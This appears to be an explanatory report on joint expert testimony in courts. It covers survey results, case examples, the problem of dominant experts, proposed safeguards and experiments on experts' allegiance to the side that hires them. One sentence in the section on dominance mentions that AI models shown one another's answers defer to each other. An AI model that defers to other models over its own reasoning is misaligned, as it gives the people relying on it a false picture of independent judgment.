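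*Streetmap* gives some idea of that help. Roth wrote that the joint session had led to "a significant measure of agreement" on the fundamental economic issues, which he did not consider particularly complex. The economists still disagreed widely about how to interpret some of their data. The session had resolved the easier disagreements, so the judge could concentrate on the harder ones, where he still had to choose between the economists.

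Nobody checked whether the judges in the survey had decided correctly. One lawyer warned that witnesses who had been "schooled up" on the issues performed better in joint sessions, and that judges found them harder to spot there than in cross-examination. A judge misled by such a witness might well have told the Council that the session was very helpful.

### Who answered, and about which cases

People who answer a questionnaire about an unusual procedure tend to have strong feelings about it, and those who liked it may have been keener to say so. The six favourable judges were also describing cases that they, or the parties, had considered suitable. Three of the judges who had never ordered joint testimony had considered it in a case and decided against it. All three thought that traditional methods would be adequate, and one mentioned a dispute over an expert's credibility.

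Jackson was struck that most of the procedure's opponents had never used it, while most people who had used it supported it. He took this as a reason to expect wider use. Experience may win people over, but the same pattern would appear if sceptics avoided the procedure. One set of construction barristers polled its members in May 2016 and received 15 replies. Seven were favourable, three were hostile, four expressed no clear view, and one said they had forgotten the procedure existed.

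Many of the answers drew on experience outside the English courts. Only four lawyers had seen joint testimony in a court in England or Wales, while 21 knew it from arbitration, where the parties pay a private decision-maker to settle their dispute. Parties can choose an arbitrator with technical qualifications, and one lawyer said the arbitrator had been well placed to lead the questioning because he or she was an expert in the field. Of the 51 experts, 22 had testified jointly in an English court. The Council found no clear difference between the views of lawyers who knew the procedure from arbitration, from courts in England and Wales, and from courts elsewhere. But with only four lawyers in the English and Welsh group, a difference would have been hard to detect.

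This makes the results less informative about a lay judge. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward (2018), in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, found a similar problem when they reviewed published UK judgments. They describe the evidence for joint testimony as "largely anecdotal and impressionistic", and much of it comes from specialist courts and tribunals whose members already know something about the experts' field. They accept that the method can work well when used skilfully, but doubt that anyone knows enough about it to justify extending it widely to general civil courts.

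There was also no comparison group, so respondents had to compare a hearing they had attended with one they imagined, as the Australian judges did when they estimated time savings.

### The judge's preparation

A judge who leads the questioning also has to prepare it, usually without the expert help that counsel have. Edwards-Stuart called this "a huge burden", roughly equivalent to writing notes for a cross-examination in each discipline. David Grant, a judge who sat on the Council's working group, said many judges do not have time to prepare a competent set of opening questions. Another judge usually had only enough reading time to skim the reports.

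Jackson accepted that joint testimony means more work, but said that the judge has to master the evidence eventually, and that doing so before the hearing makes the judgment much easier to write. This is reasonable for a case that ends in a judgment, but most of the cases in the Manchester pilot settled. If the parties settle on the morning of the trial, the judge has spent days preparing questions that won't be used. The Council also warned that shorter hearings may partly shift costs from the parties to the public, which pays for the judge's reading time.

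Poor preparation can affect the result as well as the timetable. Some experts complained that a judge who did not yet understand their field had missed the questions that mattered. Another asked what safeguards there would be if the judge "got off on the wrong track". Suppose the judge in the cracked-wall case has read about tree roots but only skimmed the evidence on trench supports. The judge may spend the morning asking both engineers about the tree, and they will answer honestly. Unless counsel or one of the engineers brings up the supports, the court may never hear the owner's best argument.

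Judges disagreed about whether this ruled out difficult cases. One thought joint testimony should be the default for valuations but was "very dangerous" for cutting-edge engineering or medicine. Grant thought it could suit technically complex cases, because the judge could use it to establish the basics before turning to the dispute. Waksman said that nobody in Manchester had rejected the procedure solely because a case was too complex, but he insisted that the judge must fully understand the issues beforehand.

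The Council proposed guidance under which judges would consider whether they knew, or could learn, enough about the subject to lead the discussion. This test is sensible but hard for judges to apply to themselves, because a judge who knows little about the subject may not realise how much there is to know.

Experts also often had little time to prepare. Eighteen of the 51 learned only on the day of the hearing that they would testify jointly, and one had five minutes' warning. Most said that knowing about the joint session made no difference to how they prepared.

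### Use since 2013

Courts were slow to use their new power. *In it together?* (Samuels, 2015) called joint testimony still very uncommon in England and very rare in medical cases. The following year, the Law Gazette said that only a small minority of lawyers had experience of it. But the Council found examples in many kinds of dispute, including forged signatures, road accidents, building defects and the care of people who could not make their own decisions.

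Judges also varied greatly in how much they used joint testimony. Some of those Jackson consulted had never tried it and did not expect to, but one experienced circuit judge who heard construction cases used it as a rule. The judge said it helped that many of the experts in disputes about party walls and tree roots knew each other, but had also found that joint testimony worked well with experts who had never met.

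Barristers' reluctance was probably one reason for the low take-up, since joint testimony takes away some of their control over the evidence. Powell, in *In the hot seat*, describes suggesting joint testimony to the leading barrister in a High Court case, who said it sounded ghastly. Weeks later, when a question came up at the trial about photographs of an accident scene, the judge called the second expert forward to deal with it alongside the first. When the judge remarked that they seemed to be hot-tubbing, the barrister agreed that it was a most sensible way to proceed. Powell never found out whether the barrister had changed his mind or was just being polite to the judge.

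Lack of training may have been another reason. When the 2013 rule came in, judges were trained in managing costs but not specifically in joint testimony.

English courts may also have had less to gain from joint testimony because they already required experts to meet and write a joint statement, which Grant called "often one of the most valuable documents in the case". If most of the benefit comes from the experts working out where they disagree, an English judge already has it before anyone testifies. The survey could not test this, because the Council asked about joint testimony as a whole and did not compare hearings with and without a joint statement.

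In 2017 the committee responsible for civil procedure changed the rule, adopting several of the Council's recommendations. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward saw the changes as an attempt to steer courts towards more judge-led sessions. Judges can still combine methods. Forsters' *"Hot tubbing" in the English Courts* describes a 2017 patent case, *Unwired Planet v Huawei*, in which the court heard the experts jointly on certain general questions and then individually. In 2019 Albion Chambers wrote that courts in England and Wales had used joint testimony "with limited enthusiasm".

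The Ministry of Justice's practice direction still includes joint testimony, but it remains the exception. According to the London law firm Kingsley Napley (2025), each expert usually testifies alongside the same party's other witnesses, though the court can order joint testimony instead. There seem to be no official figures for how often judges order it, so it is impossible to say whether its use has grown since the Council's survey.

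## Joint sessions that went well or badly, and the problem of the dominant expert

Some joint sessions have gone very well and others very badly, which may be one reason lawyers and experts disagree so much about the method. Comparing a few trials suggests some of what a session needs to help the judge. As with the reported time savings, though, most accounts come from the judges who ran the sessions.

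### Three trials

In *Re Baby X*, a 2011 case about the care of a disabled child, the expert evidence took under four hours instead of the expected two days. Three experts had analysed the key issues, and Mr Justice Ryder drew up a list of topics from their reports and discussions and invited counsel to contribute. All the parties agreed to a joint session, and the experts took the oath together. Ryder then took one topic at a time and put the same questions to each expert, encouraging them to add to their own evidence or explain someone else's. After each topic, each advocate could question the experts about it. In a passage the Civil Justice Council quotes, he praised the coherence of the evidence and the experts' attention to the key issues "rather than adversarial point scoring".

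In *Streetmap v Google* (2016), an online mapping company accused Google of abusing its dominant position, and an economist for each side testified about how to measure searches for online maps. Mr Justice Roth gave each economist 10 to 15 minutes for an opening statement, led the questioning himself and let them question each other. They came to agree on much of the underlying economics but still disagreed widely about what some of their data meant. Experts often disagree in this way. For example, two economists may accept that a dominant firm can harm a rival by diverting its customers, but disagree about how many of the lost customers would have left anyway. More discussion may not settle this, because each has already heard and rejected the other's reading of the figures.

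Roth also had to decide when the economists had given enough evidence. Streetmap's counsel chose not to cross-examine. Google's counsel wanted to pursue some points, but Roth cut the questioning short because he thought the joint session had already covered them.

*Perpetual Trustees v Ford* (2008), in the Supreme Court of New South Wales, went much worse. Edmond quotes Justice Harrison, who found that the joint session served "to highlight the absence of any likelihood of agreement" between the experts on important issues. It then "degenerated" into "an interdisciplinary brawl".

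Learning that the experts will never agree can still help a judge, who can stop looking for a middle position and start asking which of them has the better reasons. A brawl is a failure because experts who are fighting tend not to answer each other's objections, and a lay judge most needs to hear those answers. Edmond adds that a transcriber may struggle to tell who said what in a free-form discussion among several people, so the judge may not be able to reconstruct the argument afterwards either.

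### Why some sessions went better

Preparation probably explains part of the difference. Ryder had his list of topics before the experts started, and Roth wrote that the process had required considerable preparation by the court. But Edmond reports nothing about how Harrison prepared, so we can't tell from these cases whether *Perpetual Trustees* lacked preparation.

Neither preparation by the experts nor a short agenda guarantees a good joint session. In *Synergy v Cessnock City Council*, a case in New South Wales's Land and Environment Court, the experts had met before the hearing, as they were supposed to, but could not agree on what they had said there. In *Time to empty the tub?*, Locke (2016) questioned the effectiveness of joint testimony after his recent experience of a trial. According to the Council, surgeons in the case he discussed, a medical negligence claim in Liverpool, testified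 jointly on "a relatively few headline questions".

The type of question may matter more. In *Gangemi*, a Western Australian case about the use of farmland, the tribunal asked two experts to confer during the hearing about what the land could produce. They ended up agreeing on all of this and drew a plan of the productive areas together. In *Harrison v Shepherd Homes*, an English case from 2011, engineers testified jointly about ten individual properties after cross-examination, and the judge said the joint session highlighted how much they agreed on. On questions like these, experts can look at the same field or wall and use much the same methods. The answer is often a matter of degree, so one expert can move a little towards the other without abandoning their approach.

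That was impossible in *Jetset Properties v Eurobodalla Shire Council*, another New South Wales case. The two groups of experts used different methods and data, and each thought the other's were useless. The judge saw no sign that either side recognised the other's professional competence. Experts from different disciplines may have a similar problem, since they can disagree about what counts as evidence. Harrison's word "interdisciplinary" suggests this contributed to the trouble in *Perpetual Trustees*. The English rule allows joint testimony only for experts from "like disciplines", which should prevent some of these sessions. But mixed panels can work. In the Coonawarra wine case, viticulturists sat with geographers, cartographers and soil scientists, and the hearing still finished in a fraction of the expected time.

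Agreement is easiest to mistake for accuracy on questions that suit compromise. Edmond warns that a compromise between town planners over the size of a building may be a poor model for a professional negligence case. If one doctor says a missed test would have saved the patient and another says it would have made no difference, the truth may not lie between them.

Good relations between the experts also seem to help, though it is hard to tell how much. In *Re N*, the 2015 case about life-sustaining treatment, Mr Justice Hayden was impressed by the doctors' respect for each other's views and their willingness to keep re-evaluating the evidence. But much of their disagreement was about terminology, which must have made it easier to respect each other's views.

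*Halverson v Dobler* is a better test, because the experts' courtesy kept the discussion useful but they still disagreed on critical issues. A patient had suffered catastrophic brain injuries, and the court had to decide whether the failure to perform an electrocardiogram was negligent and had caused them. The cardiologists wrote reports, met, and then testified together, one of them by video link. McClellan, who tried the case, thought that they discussed the problem objectively and wanted to help the court. He was also the method's leading advocate and had used it often, and Edmond asks how well such sessions go under less experienced or less enthusiastic judges.

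Jackson quotes the Australian barrister Jim Delany, who urged caution about joint testimony but conceded that it "can be very effective" if everyone does their job properly. That is a demanding condition, and if supporters can blame every bad session on someone not doing their job, no number of bad sessions will count against the method.

### How one expert can dominate another

An orderly session can still mislead the judge if one expert's view prevails because of confidence, seniority or speaking order rather than merit. Lay judges are particularly exposed to this dominance effect because they cannot fully check the experts' reasoning and have to rely partly on how the experts behave. In *Halverson*, McClellan said he was impressed by a general practitioner who made reasonable concessions, and noted that two others had not always done so. Edmond objects that clarity and a willingness to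 concede do not establish that an opinion is reliable. An expert may also concede nothing because their opinion is correct.

Respondents to the Council's 2016 survey described several forms of dominance. One lawyer had seen an expert defer to a more senior colleague. Researchers have observed similar deference in AI models that are shown one another's answers. An expert said that the method works if the experts have equal status, but that in this expert's specialism they very often did not. Another described the session as almost a case of "who dominates wins", in which the direction of the discussion "changed at will".

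A third expert had no warning of the joint session and already knew the opposing expert. "I tended to react by becoming more vocal", this expert wrote, while the other became less so. As a result, the judge presumably heard more of one opinion than of the other. This account is more convincing than a complaint from the quieter expert would be, because it comes from the one who gained the advantage. It also suggests that an expert can dominate without intending to, by talking more when nervous.

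Speaking order caused a different problem for a claimant's expert who sat first in a row of three. The other two, both instructed by defendants, covered the same clinical area. They could comment on the first expert's evidence, but the first expert had already finished and could not respond to theirs. After a while, the first expert spoke out of turn to ask for permission to reply, and the judge gave it. A more timid witness might have stayed silent, and the judge might have concluded that the witness had no answer.

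Edmond heard a similar worry from a barrister in New South Wales, who feared that "the force of the personality rather than the logic of the evidence" would win. The experts De Villiers interviewed in Western Australia generally thought seniority had little influence, but they were talking about their private meetings, where no judge was present.

The Council did not ask how often one expert dominated another. It did ask about several features of the session that could make dominance more or less likely:

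| What happened in the session | Lawyers who said yes | Experts who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts got exactly the same questions | 18 of 32 (56%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| The judge alternated the order of questioning | 24 of 32 (75%) | 19 of 49 (39%) |
| The experts could question each other | 18 of 32 (56%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Counsel could object to the judge's questions | 17 of 31 (55%) | 28 of 49 (57%) |

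39 per cent of the experts said that they did not get the same questions as their counterpart. This can be fair. One lawyer explained that the judge had directed questions to whichever expert had the relevant expertise. In the dispute about the cracked wall, if only the builder's engineer had inspected the trench supports, the judge would have good reason to ask only that engineer about their condition. It would be harder to justify asking one engineer for an explanation and the other only for a yes or no.

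The answers about order are harder to interpret. About 61 per cent of the experts said the judge did not alternate, while 75 per cent of the lawyers said the judge did. The two groups were mostly describing different hearings. Most of the lawyers knew joint testimony from arbitration, and arbitrators may be more careful about order than judges. The question was also ambiguous, since a lawyer who saw the judge turn from one expert to the other and back might call that alternating, while an expert who always had to answer second would not. The survey shows that many experts felt judges had not alternated, but it can't show how often judges did.

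Fewer than a third of the experts said the judge had invited them to question the other expert directly. McClellan regards such questioning as one of the method's main strengths, so many of these sessions may have lacked a feature that the method's supporters assume is present.

### Would a weak expert fail anyway?

Alex Gunning, a barrister who has often seen joint sessions in arbitration, told the Council that he did not consider dominant personalities much of a problem. Parties try to choose experts who will do well under cross-examination, and he saw no reason why another expert should dominate such people. He added that an expert who would be outmatched in a joint session would probably also be embarrassed in cross-examination. Chris Easton, a building surveyor who had testified jointly four times, likewise thought that a joint session merely exposes a weak expert's inadequate evidence,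 although he warned the stronger expert not to appear overbearing.

This is a good answer when the opinion itself is weak. If the owner's engineer never measured the gaps between the trench supports, a barrister or the other engineer can expose that, and it ought to weaken the owner's case.

But an expert can hold a sound opinion and defend it badly. Suppose the owner's engineer is right about the trench but is fairly junior and once trained under the builder's engineer. In ordinary cross-examination, the builder's barrister might ask hostile questions, but the junior engineer would not have to contradict a former teacher in the next seat. The owner's barrister could then ask more questions to repair any damage. In a joint session, the junior engineer may soften the opinion out of deference, and the owner's barrister may have no chance to repair the damage. Only seven of 50 experts in the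 survey said that counsel re-examined their own witnesses after the judge's questions.

Gunning's reply also assumes that joint sessions and cross-examination expose the same experts, which some of the lawyers in the survey doubted. One thought that joint testimony "lets very poor experts off the hook", while another thought that weaker experts might find it harder. If either is right about some cases, the choice of procedure can affect which expert looks better.

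The reply also doesn't address the difficulty faced by the claimant's expert who spoke before the two defence experts. The order of speaking caused that difficulty, so a confident expert with an excellent opinion would have faced it too.

Cross-examination has its own bias towards people who stay calm, as the fire assessor Birkett questioned showed when he could not answer the question about brass. Joint sessions should therefore be compared with cross-examination, which the survey could not do because it had no comparison group. A researcher could compare them using mock hearings in which the more hesitant expert has the sounder opinion half the time. Some judges would hear a pair of experts in a joint session, others would hear the same pair cross-examined separately, and the researcher would count how often each group chose the sounder opinion. If Gunning is right, hesitant experts with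 sound opinions should do no worse in the joint sessions than under cross-examination.

### Safeguards

The Council proposed several safeguards in draft guidance for judges. It based them on interviews, survey answers and its members' experience, but did not test them. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) reported that no empirical studies of joint or back-to-back testimony were available in the United States.

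The judge should first consider whether the experts are getting equivalent questions, or at least an equivalent opportunity to address each issue. The wording need not be identical. In the wall case, the judge could ask one engineer why the supports failed and the other why they held. Equivalent questioning protects an expert against a judge who has already taken a side. One expert in the survey had experienced this problem, describing a tribunal "clearly shutting down one expert". It doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the issue and asks both experts the same irrelevant question.

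Alternating the order lets each expert answer first on some issues and second on others. The first speaker can frame the issue, while the second can respond to everything the first has said. Alternation spreads these advantages across the hearing but doesn't remove them from any single issue. If the case depends on the trench, an expert who had to go first on that issue gains little from going second on the clay.

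A right of reply on every issue would deal with this more directly. One judge in Singapore let experts raise their hands to comment out of turn. An expert who took part thought this worked well but "certainly advantaged the more fluent and best prepared experts". Correcting for speaking order in this way can therefore make differences in confidence matter more, unless the judge also asks the quieter expert to reply.

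The effect of speaking order would be fairly easy to test. Judges could toss a coin to decide which expert speaks first on each issue, and a researcher could record whose opinion they accepted. Existing cases are much less informative because claimants traditionally present their evidence first, so any effect of going first is hard to separate from the strength of claimants' cases.

Neither measure fully corrects the imbalance when one expert faces two or more and the larger side gets more turns. The Council's guidance lists this as something to consider before ordering a joint session. Large panels can also leave everyone short of time. A lawyer who had seen seven experts testify together over two days said each had very limited opportunity to speak. But Roger Clements, a member of the Council's working group, had testified in New South Wales with eight experts and thought each had ample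 opportunity. Much therefore depends on how the judge manages the session.

Equal seating is meant to give the experts the same standing. Courts have tried many arrangements, including two chairs in the witness box, the press seats, and office chairs in the middle of the room, where the experts kept turning to face whoever was asking the question. In *SSE v Hochtief*, a Scottish case about a collapsed tunnel, the experts sat in the jury box and passed round a microphone, and only the person holding it could speak. That rule probably did more to prevent interruptions than the seating.

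The Council asked about the effect of only one of these measures, seating. Fourteen of 21 lawyers said that a changed layout had improved the expert's experience of giving evidence, but only 12 of 42 experts agreed. Some of the experts who said no may have testified in a courtroom with no changes, since only about half of the experts reported a change. An expert's comfort is also a poor measure of whether the judge gave both opinions a fair hearing.

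The Council also wanted judges to consider letting counsel ask questions after each topic, as Ryder did in *Re Baby X*, instead of at the end. While the judge still remembers the discussion, counsel can then bring out a point that a quiet expert failed to make. In the wind farm case, Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart gave each side about ten minutes to cross-examine on each topic, between the two rounds of joint questioning.

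Counsel may not make full use of the opportunity to challenge the experts. One lawyer felt slightly inhibited from doing so for fear of trying the tribunal's patience. Counsel can also lose control of the discussion. In one case, a barrister who had been cross-examining some of the accountants asked the others whether they had anything to add. Each tried to make a speech, and he lost his train of questioning.

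Matching the experts' seniority is a way of choosing which cases get a joint session. Under the guidance, the judge considers whether the experts are roughly equal in seniority, expertise and qualifications, and whether any animosity between them would interfere. If the judge decides against a joint session, the senior expert will still testify, and the Council had no evidence that judges are less swayed by an impressive career when they hear the experts separately. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal's favourable results can't settle this, because its members often rejected joint testimony for unequal pairs. Matching is also partly outside the court's control, since a richer party can usually afford a more eminent expert.

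The last safeguard applies when a party seriously challenges an expert's competence, independence or credibility. The Council thought joint testimony generally unsuitable then, but suggested that a judge could divide the hearing, so that counsel cross-examines the expert about credibility in the traditional way and the experts discuss the other issues together. This makes sense because counsel is usually better placed than a colleague to ask about fees or past work for the same client. Colleagues also don't reliably restrain a partisan expert. In *Seven Network v News*, a dispute over the rights to televise Australian football, the judge found that one expert tended to argue the case for the telecommunications company Telstra, even with other experts present.

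Dividing the hearing works best if the judge knows about the challenge early, but the Council noted that parties might not raise one until the first day of the trial. It also depends on someone suspecting the expert. If an expert leans towards the client without anyone, perhaps even the expert, noticing, counsel will have no reason to ask for a separate cross-examination.

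## An experiment on whether conferring makes experts less partisan

Australian judges expected experts to become less partisan when they testified beside a respected colleague. Only one experiment seems to have tested this directly, and joint testimony made no visible difference. The experiment was small, so it is better evidence that experts remain partisan after conferring than that conferring has no effect.

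### How far experts lean towards the side that hires them

Some of the best evidence of adversarial allegiance comes from risk assessments of sex offenders. In some Texas trials, each side's expert scores the same offender on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a widely used measure of psychopathy. Outside court, trained experts usually give the same person similar scores. But in a 2008 study of 23 trials, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues found that the prosecution's experts gave much higher scores than the defence's. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the size of the gap as d = 1.03.

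The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical member falls from the group's average. If prosecution experts give an average score of 28 and defence experts 20, and experts on each side typically differ from their side's average by 8, then d is 1. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

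The trials could not show why the scores differed. Lawyers might have chosen experts who already tended to give high or low scores, or the experts might have begun to favour their side after taking the job. Murrie and his colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning experts to sides at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists for what looked like a real consulting job. Each expert met a lawyer who pretended to hire them for the prosecution or the defence and hinted at more paid work later. All the experts then received the same four offender files.

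The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution still tended to give higher scores. According to Short, the statistically significant gaps on the psychopathy checklist ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. On a second instrument, which leaves less to the expert's judgement, the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.42 and were not significant.

Lawyers' choices cannot explain these gaps, because the experts were assigned to sides at random. The gaps might be larger in real cases, where experts spend more time with the lawyers and may see different documents. Real experts can also hope for future work, which the experiment hinted at. Pepper, a judge in New South Wales, writes that her court draws on a limited pool of experts, who have reason to stay on good terms with the people who hire them. But Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side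 That Retains Them* that some of the experts showed no bias.

Experts are also poor at noticing their own bias. Murrie and Boccaccini's report to their funder, reproduced on Grantome, describes two follow-up surveys of the participants. All the respondents agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it themselves. Older clinicians suspected younger ones of it, and public-sector clinicians suspected those in private practice. An expert who is unaware of their bias could sincerely sign a court's code of conduct and still favour the client.

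Experts' existing attitudes matter too, because they affect which jobs experts accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists who they would work for in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. So a minority of the psychologists chose sides this way, on a subject that arouses unusually strong feelings.

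The quality of the evidence also affects how partisan experts are. In 2016 Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 specialists to review a police interview with a five-year-old who had allegedly been abused. The researchers randomly varied which side hired the specialist and how leading the police officer's questions were. The specialists planned testimony that favoured the side that had hired them when the interview was reasonably sound, but not when it was badly flawed. (The headline of Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, has this backwards.) Even with the sounder interview, the hiring side mainly changed what the specialists planned to emphasise and did not significantly change their ratings of the child's accuracy.

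### The test of joint testimony

In *Testing the waters*, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested whether joint testimony reduces experts' allegiance to the side that hired them. Clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluated whether a fictional defendant was criminally responsible. According to the team's report to the US National Science Foundation (also on Grantome), the defendant had taken part in a bank robbery, and the experts had to assess his mental state.

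The researchers first classed participants as favouring the prosecution or the defence, judging by their existing attitudes. They then randomly assigned them to traditional testimony, joint testimony or work for the court. Experts in the first two groups worked for the side they already favoured. Before testifying, each expert in the joint testimony group also wrote a report with an opposing expert.

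Participants judged whether the defendant was responsible, and rated how strongly they thought so, after reviewing the evidence, again after completing a report and again after testifying. The researchers predicted that the traditional experts would become more partisan over time and the joint experts less so.

The joint experts did not become less partisan. In both formats, prosecution experts rated the defendant as far more responsible than defence experts did (d = 1.87). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen defence expert about nine times in ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.06 to 2.67, and even the lower end is a large gap. The joint experts' reports did not differ from the traditional experts' reports, and the two groups' testimony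 differed only slightly in content.

The researchers also compared the average rating of all the joint experts with that of all the traditional experts, and found a difference of only d = 0.04. This comparison can't show whether joint testimony reduces partisanship, because averaging the two sides together hides the gap between them. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, traditional prosecution experts average 8 and traditional defence experts average 4, while the joint experts average 6.5 and 5.5. Joint testimony would have removed most of the partisanship, but both formats would average 6, and d would be zero. The more relevant finding is that the two sides stayed far apart in both formats and did not converge over time.

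The paper's abstract gives the confidence interval for this comparison as 0.64 to 0.71, which must be a mistake, because that range does not contain 0.04. A lost minus sign would explain the error, since the midpoint of -0.64 and 0.71 is about 0.04.

### What the experiment could have missed

Many participants dropped out. Ninety-three gave the first ratings, 52 completed a report and 48 testified. The first ratings came before anyone had conferred, so the evidence on the effects of conferral and joint testimony comes from only about half of the original sample.

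Dividing 48 people among three formats and two attitudes leaves about eight in each group, if people dropped out evenly. With groups that small, the margin of error is about one standard deviation for the gap between prosecution and defence experts in one format, and about 1.4 for the difference between the gaps in two formats. The experiment could easily have missed a substantial benefit, such as joint testimony halving a gap of 1.87. Comparing each person's ratings over time makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but probably not enough to rule out a moderate effect.

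Dropout could also have biased the results. If participants who felt least comfortable defending a side were more likely to leave, those who testified would have been more partisan than the group that started.

The cause of the 1.87 gap is also unclear. The prosecution experts favoured the prosecution before they saw the evidence, so their ratings might reflect their attitudes, their role or both. According to the report on Grantome, the court-appointed experts' prior attitudes did not influence their ratings. A gap as large as 1.87 would probably have shown up among them even in groups of eight, so attitudes alone are unlikely to explain all of it. Working for a side may have encouraged participants to act on attitudes that they would otherwise have set aside. The researchers could have separated the two causes better by also assigning some participants to the side they did not favour.

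An older experiment also suggests that an expert's role affects their opinion. *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1989 study in which Randy Otto asked clinical psychology students for an opinion on a defendant's sanity. Those he assigned to the prosecution were more likely to recommend a guilty verdict than those assigned to the defence.

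The simulation differed from a real trial in ways that could have affected partisanship in either direction. The participants had no real client and no prospect of further fees, which should have made it easier to concede a point. But they also had little professional reputation at stake, and the judges' theory depends on experts not wanting to look foolish in front of a colleague. The subject may also matter. Whether a defendant was criminally responsible is largely a matter of judgement, whereas engineers who disagree about a cracked wall can go back and measure it. Joint testimony might reduce partisanship more for engineers, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

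The judges may still have accurately described what they saw. Experts who sit together may be more courteous and concede more small points without changing their conclusions. But in the experiment, joint testimony had almost the same content as traditional testimony, so there is little sign even of this.

### Other ways to reduce allegiance

No replication of the experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. Researchers have tested few other remedies for biased experts. *A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment* (Neal, Lienert and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on bias in forensic mental health. Of 17 studies that tested for some form of bias, ten found it, four found it in part and three did not. Only three studies tested whether a particular remedy worked, and two of those found a significant effect.

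Conferring may help by making an expert properly consider the rival explanation. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested whether experts could do this alone. They gave 159 people with training in credibility assessment, many of them students, an ambiguous file about suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant worked for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Half of them used a table to check each piece of evidence against three explanations: that the abuse had happened, that the accuser was lying, or that someone had influenced the accuser's account. They were to favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

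The table made no significant difference. The hiring side did not significantly affect how credible participants found the allegation. However, when choosing the most important evidence, those working for the defence chose more evidence against the accuser than those working for the accuser's lawyer, although this result was only just significant. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters from the hiring lawyers. One produced allegiance and the other did not, so a letter from a lawyer may be too weak to produce the effect reliably.

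Like McAuliff and Arter's specialists, these participants showed their allegiance more in the evidence they selected than in their ratings. In joint testimony, each expert can point out evidence the other has left out, so the judge might get a more balanced account even if neither expert becomes less partisan.

Courts also try to reduce bias by reminding experts of their duty to be impartial. Short tested such a reminder on 38 undergraduates, who read a police interrogation, a defence lawyer's emails and an expert's report. Those who also read about an expert's duties sided with the defence as much as the others did. But the students were not experts, and with so few of them the study could reliably detect only a large effect.

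Experts who confer also learn what their colleagues think. Wong and colleagues tested the effect of this using a question with a provable answer. In their fictional case, 10 per cent of the people in a building had used a stairwell. Recognition software correctly identified 99 per cent of those people, but also wrongly identified 11 per cent of everyone else. The software identified the defendant as having used the stairwell, and participants had to estimate the probability that this was correct. Out of 1,000 people, the software would correctly identify 99 of the 100 who used the stairwell and wrongly identify 99 of the 900 who did not, so the answer is 50 per cent.

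Of the participants who answered without help, 88 per cent got it wrong. The researchers then told them that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously answered 50 per cent, and let them change their answers. Their average error fell only from about 34 percentage points to 28, even though they had just been told the correct answer. However, they had not seen the panel's reasoning, whereas experts who confer can explain their reasons to each other. Ten of the 12 panel members had been right from the start, and the other two corrected their answers in the next round, one of them persuaded by the others' written arguments.

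In the same experiment, experts who did not know which side had hired them were not clearly more accurate than those who did. Participants working for the prosecution made slightly larger errors than those working for the defence, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

If conferral does not remove partisanship, courts could try to start with less partisan experts. Perillo's team tested whether joint testimony would lead lawyers to choose such experts. According to the report on Grantome, lawyers read about the case and assessed six experts' CVs. They rated the most biased experts as the most desirable under both formats, but 56 per cent chose to hire a highly credible expert with little bias. The format did not affect whom they hired. The team suggested court-appointed experts as one remedy, because the court-appointed experts in its study had been less biased. But if the judge hears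 no other expert, Downes's objection to relying on a single expert still applies.

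## Experiments on whether lay people judge conflicting experts better

Experts who stay partisan could still help a lay judge if each exposes the weak points in the other's evidence. Psychologists have tested this mostly with mock jurors, volunteers who read, hear or watch a staged trial and give a verdict. In most of these experiments, hearing a second expert disagree did little to help people tell good evidence from bad. They sometimes did better when someone explained a flaw in the evidence in a way they could follow. Only one experiment seems to have given mock jurors joint testimony, which did not improve their understanding.

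### Feeling informed, understanding and deciding correctly

Suppose a juror has to decide whether a chemical causes cancer. One toxicologist relies on an experiment in which many rats exposed to the chemical developed tumours, but which had no control group of unexposed rats. The other relies on a sound experiment that found no link. The juror may feel that she understood the testimony, and a researcher could check by asking her why the control group matters. (Without one, nobody can tell how many of the rats would have developed tumours anyway.) Whether she reaches the right verdict is a separate question, because she might miss the point about the control group and still side with the second toxicologist because he spoke more clearly.

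People can easily feel better informed than they are. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors Evaluate Forensic Expert Testimony* cites research in which jurors were overconfident about their understanding of forensic evidence. It also describes a 1987 experiment by Thompson and Schumann, who told participants that an innocent defendant's hair would have a two per cent chance of matching the perpetrator's. Some concluded that the defendant was 98 per cent likely to be guilty. As in the stairwell problem, this overlooks how many innocent people would also match. These participants could still have felt well informed, which is one reason to be careful with the English judges' reports that joint testimony had helped them.

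Real trials rarely show whether a verdict was correct. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, points out that many cases have no single correct verdict, since the outcome also depends on which witnesses the jury believes and how it interprets the facts. Even when there is a correct answer, the court usually has no better way to find it than the trial itself. Researchers have therefore often compared juries with judges. In a 1966 study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78 per cent of criminal trials and the same share of civil trials. This agreement suggests that juries were right only if the judges were right, and on scientific questions the judges may not have been. Hans cites a finding that about 7 per cent of US federal judges majored in science or technology.

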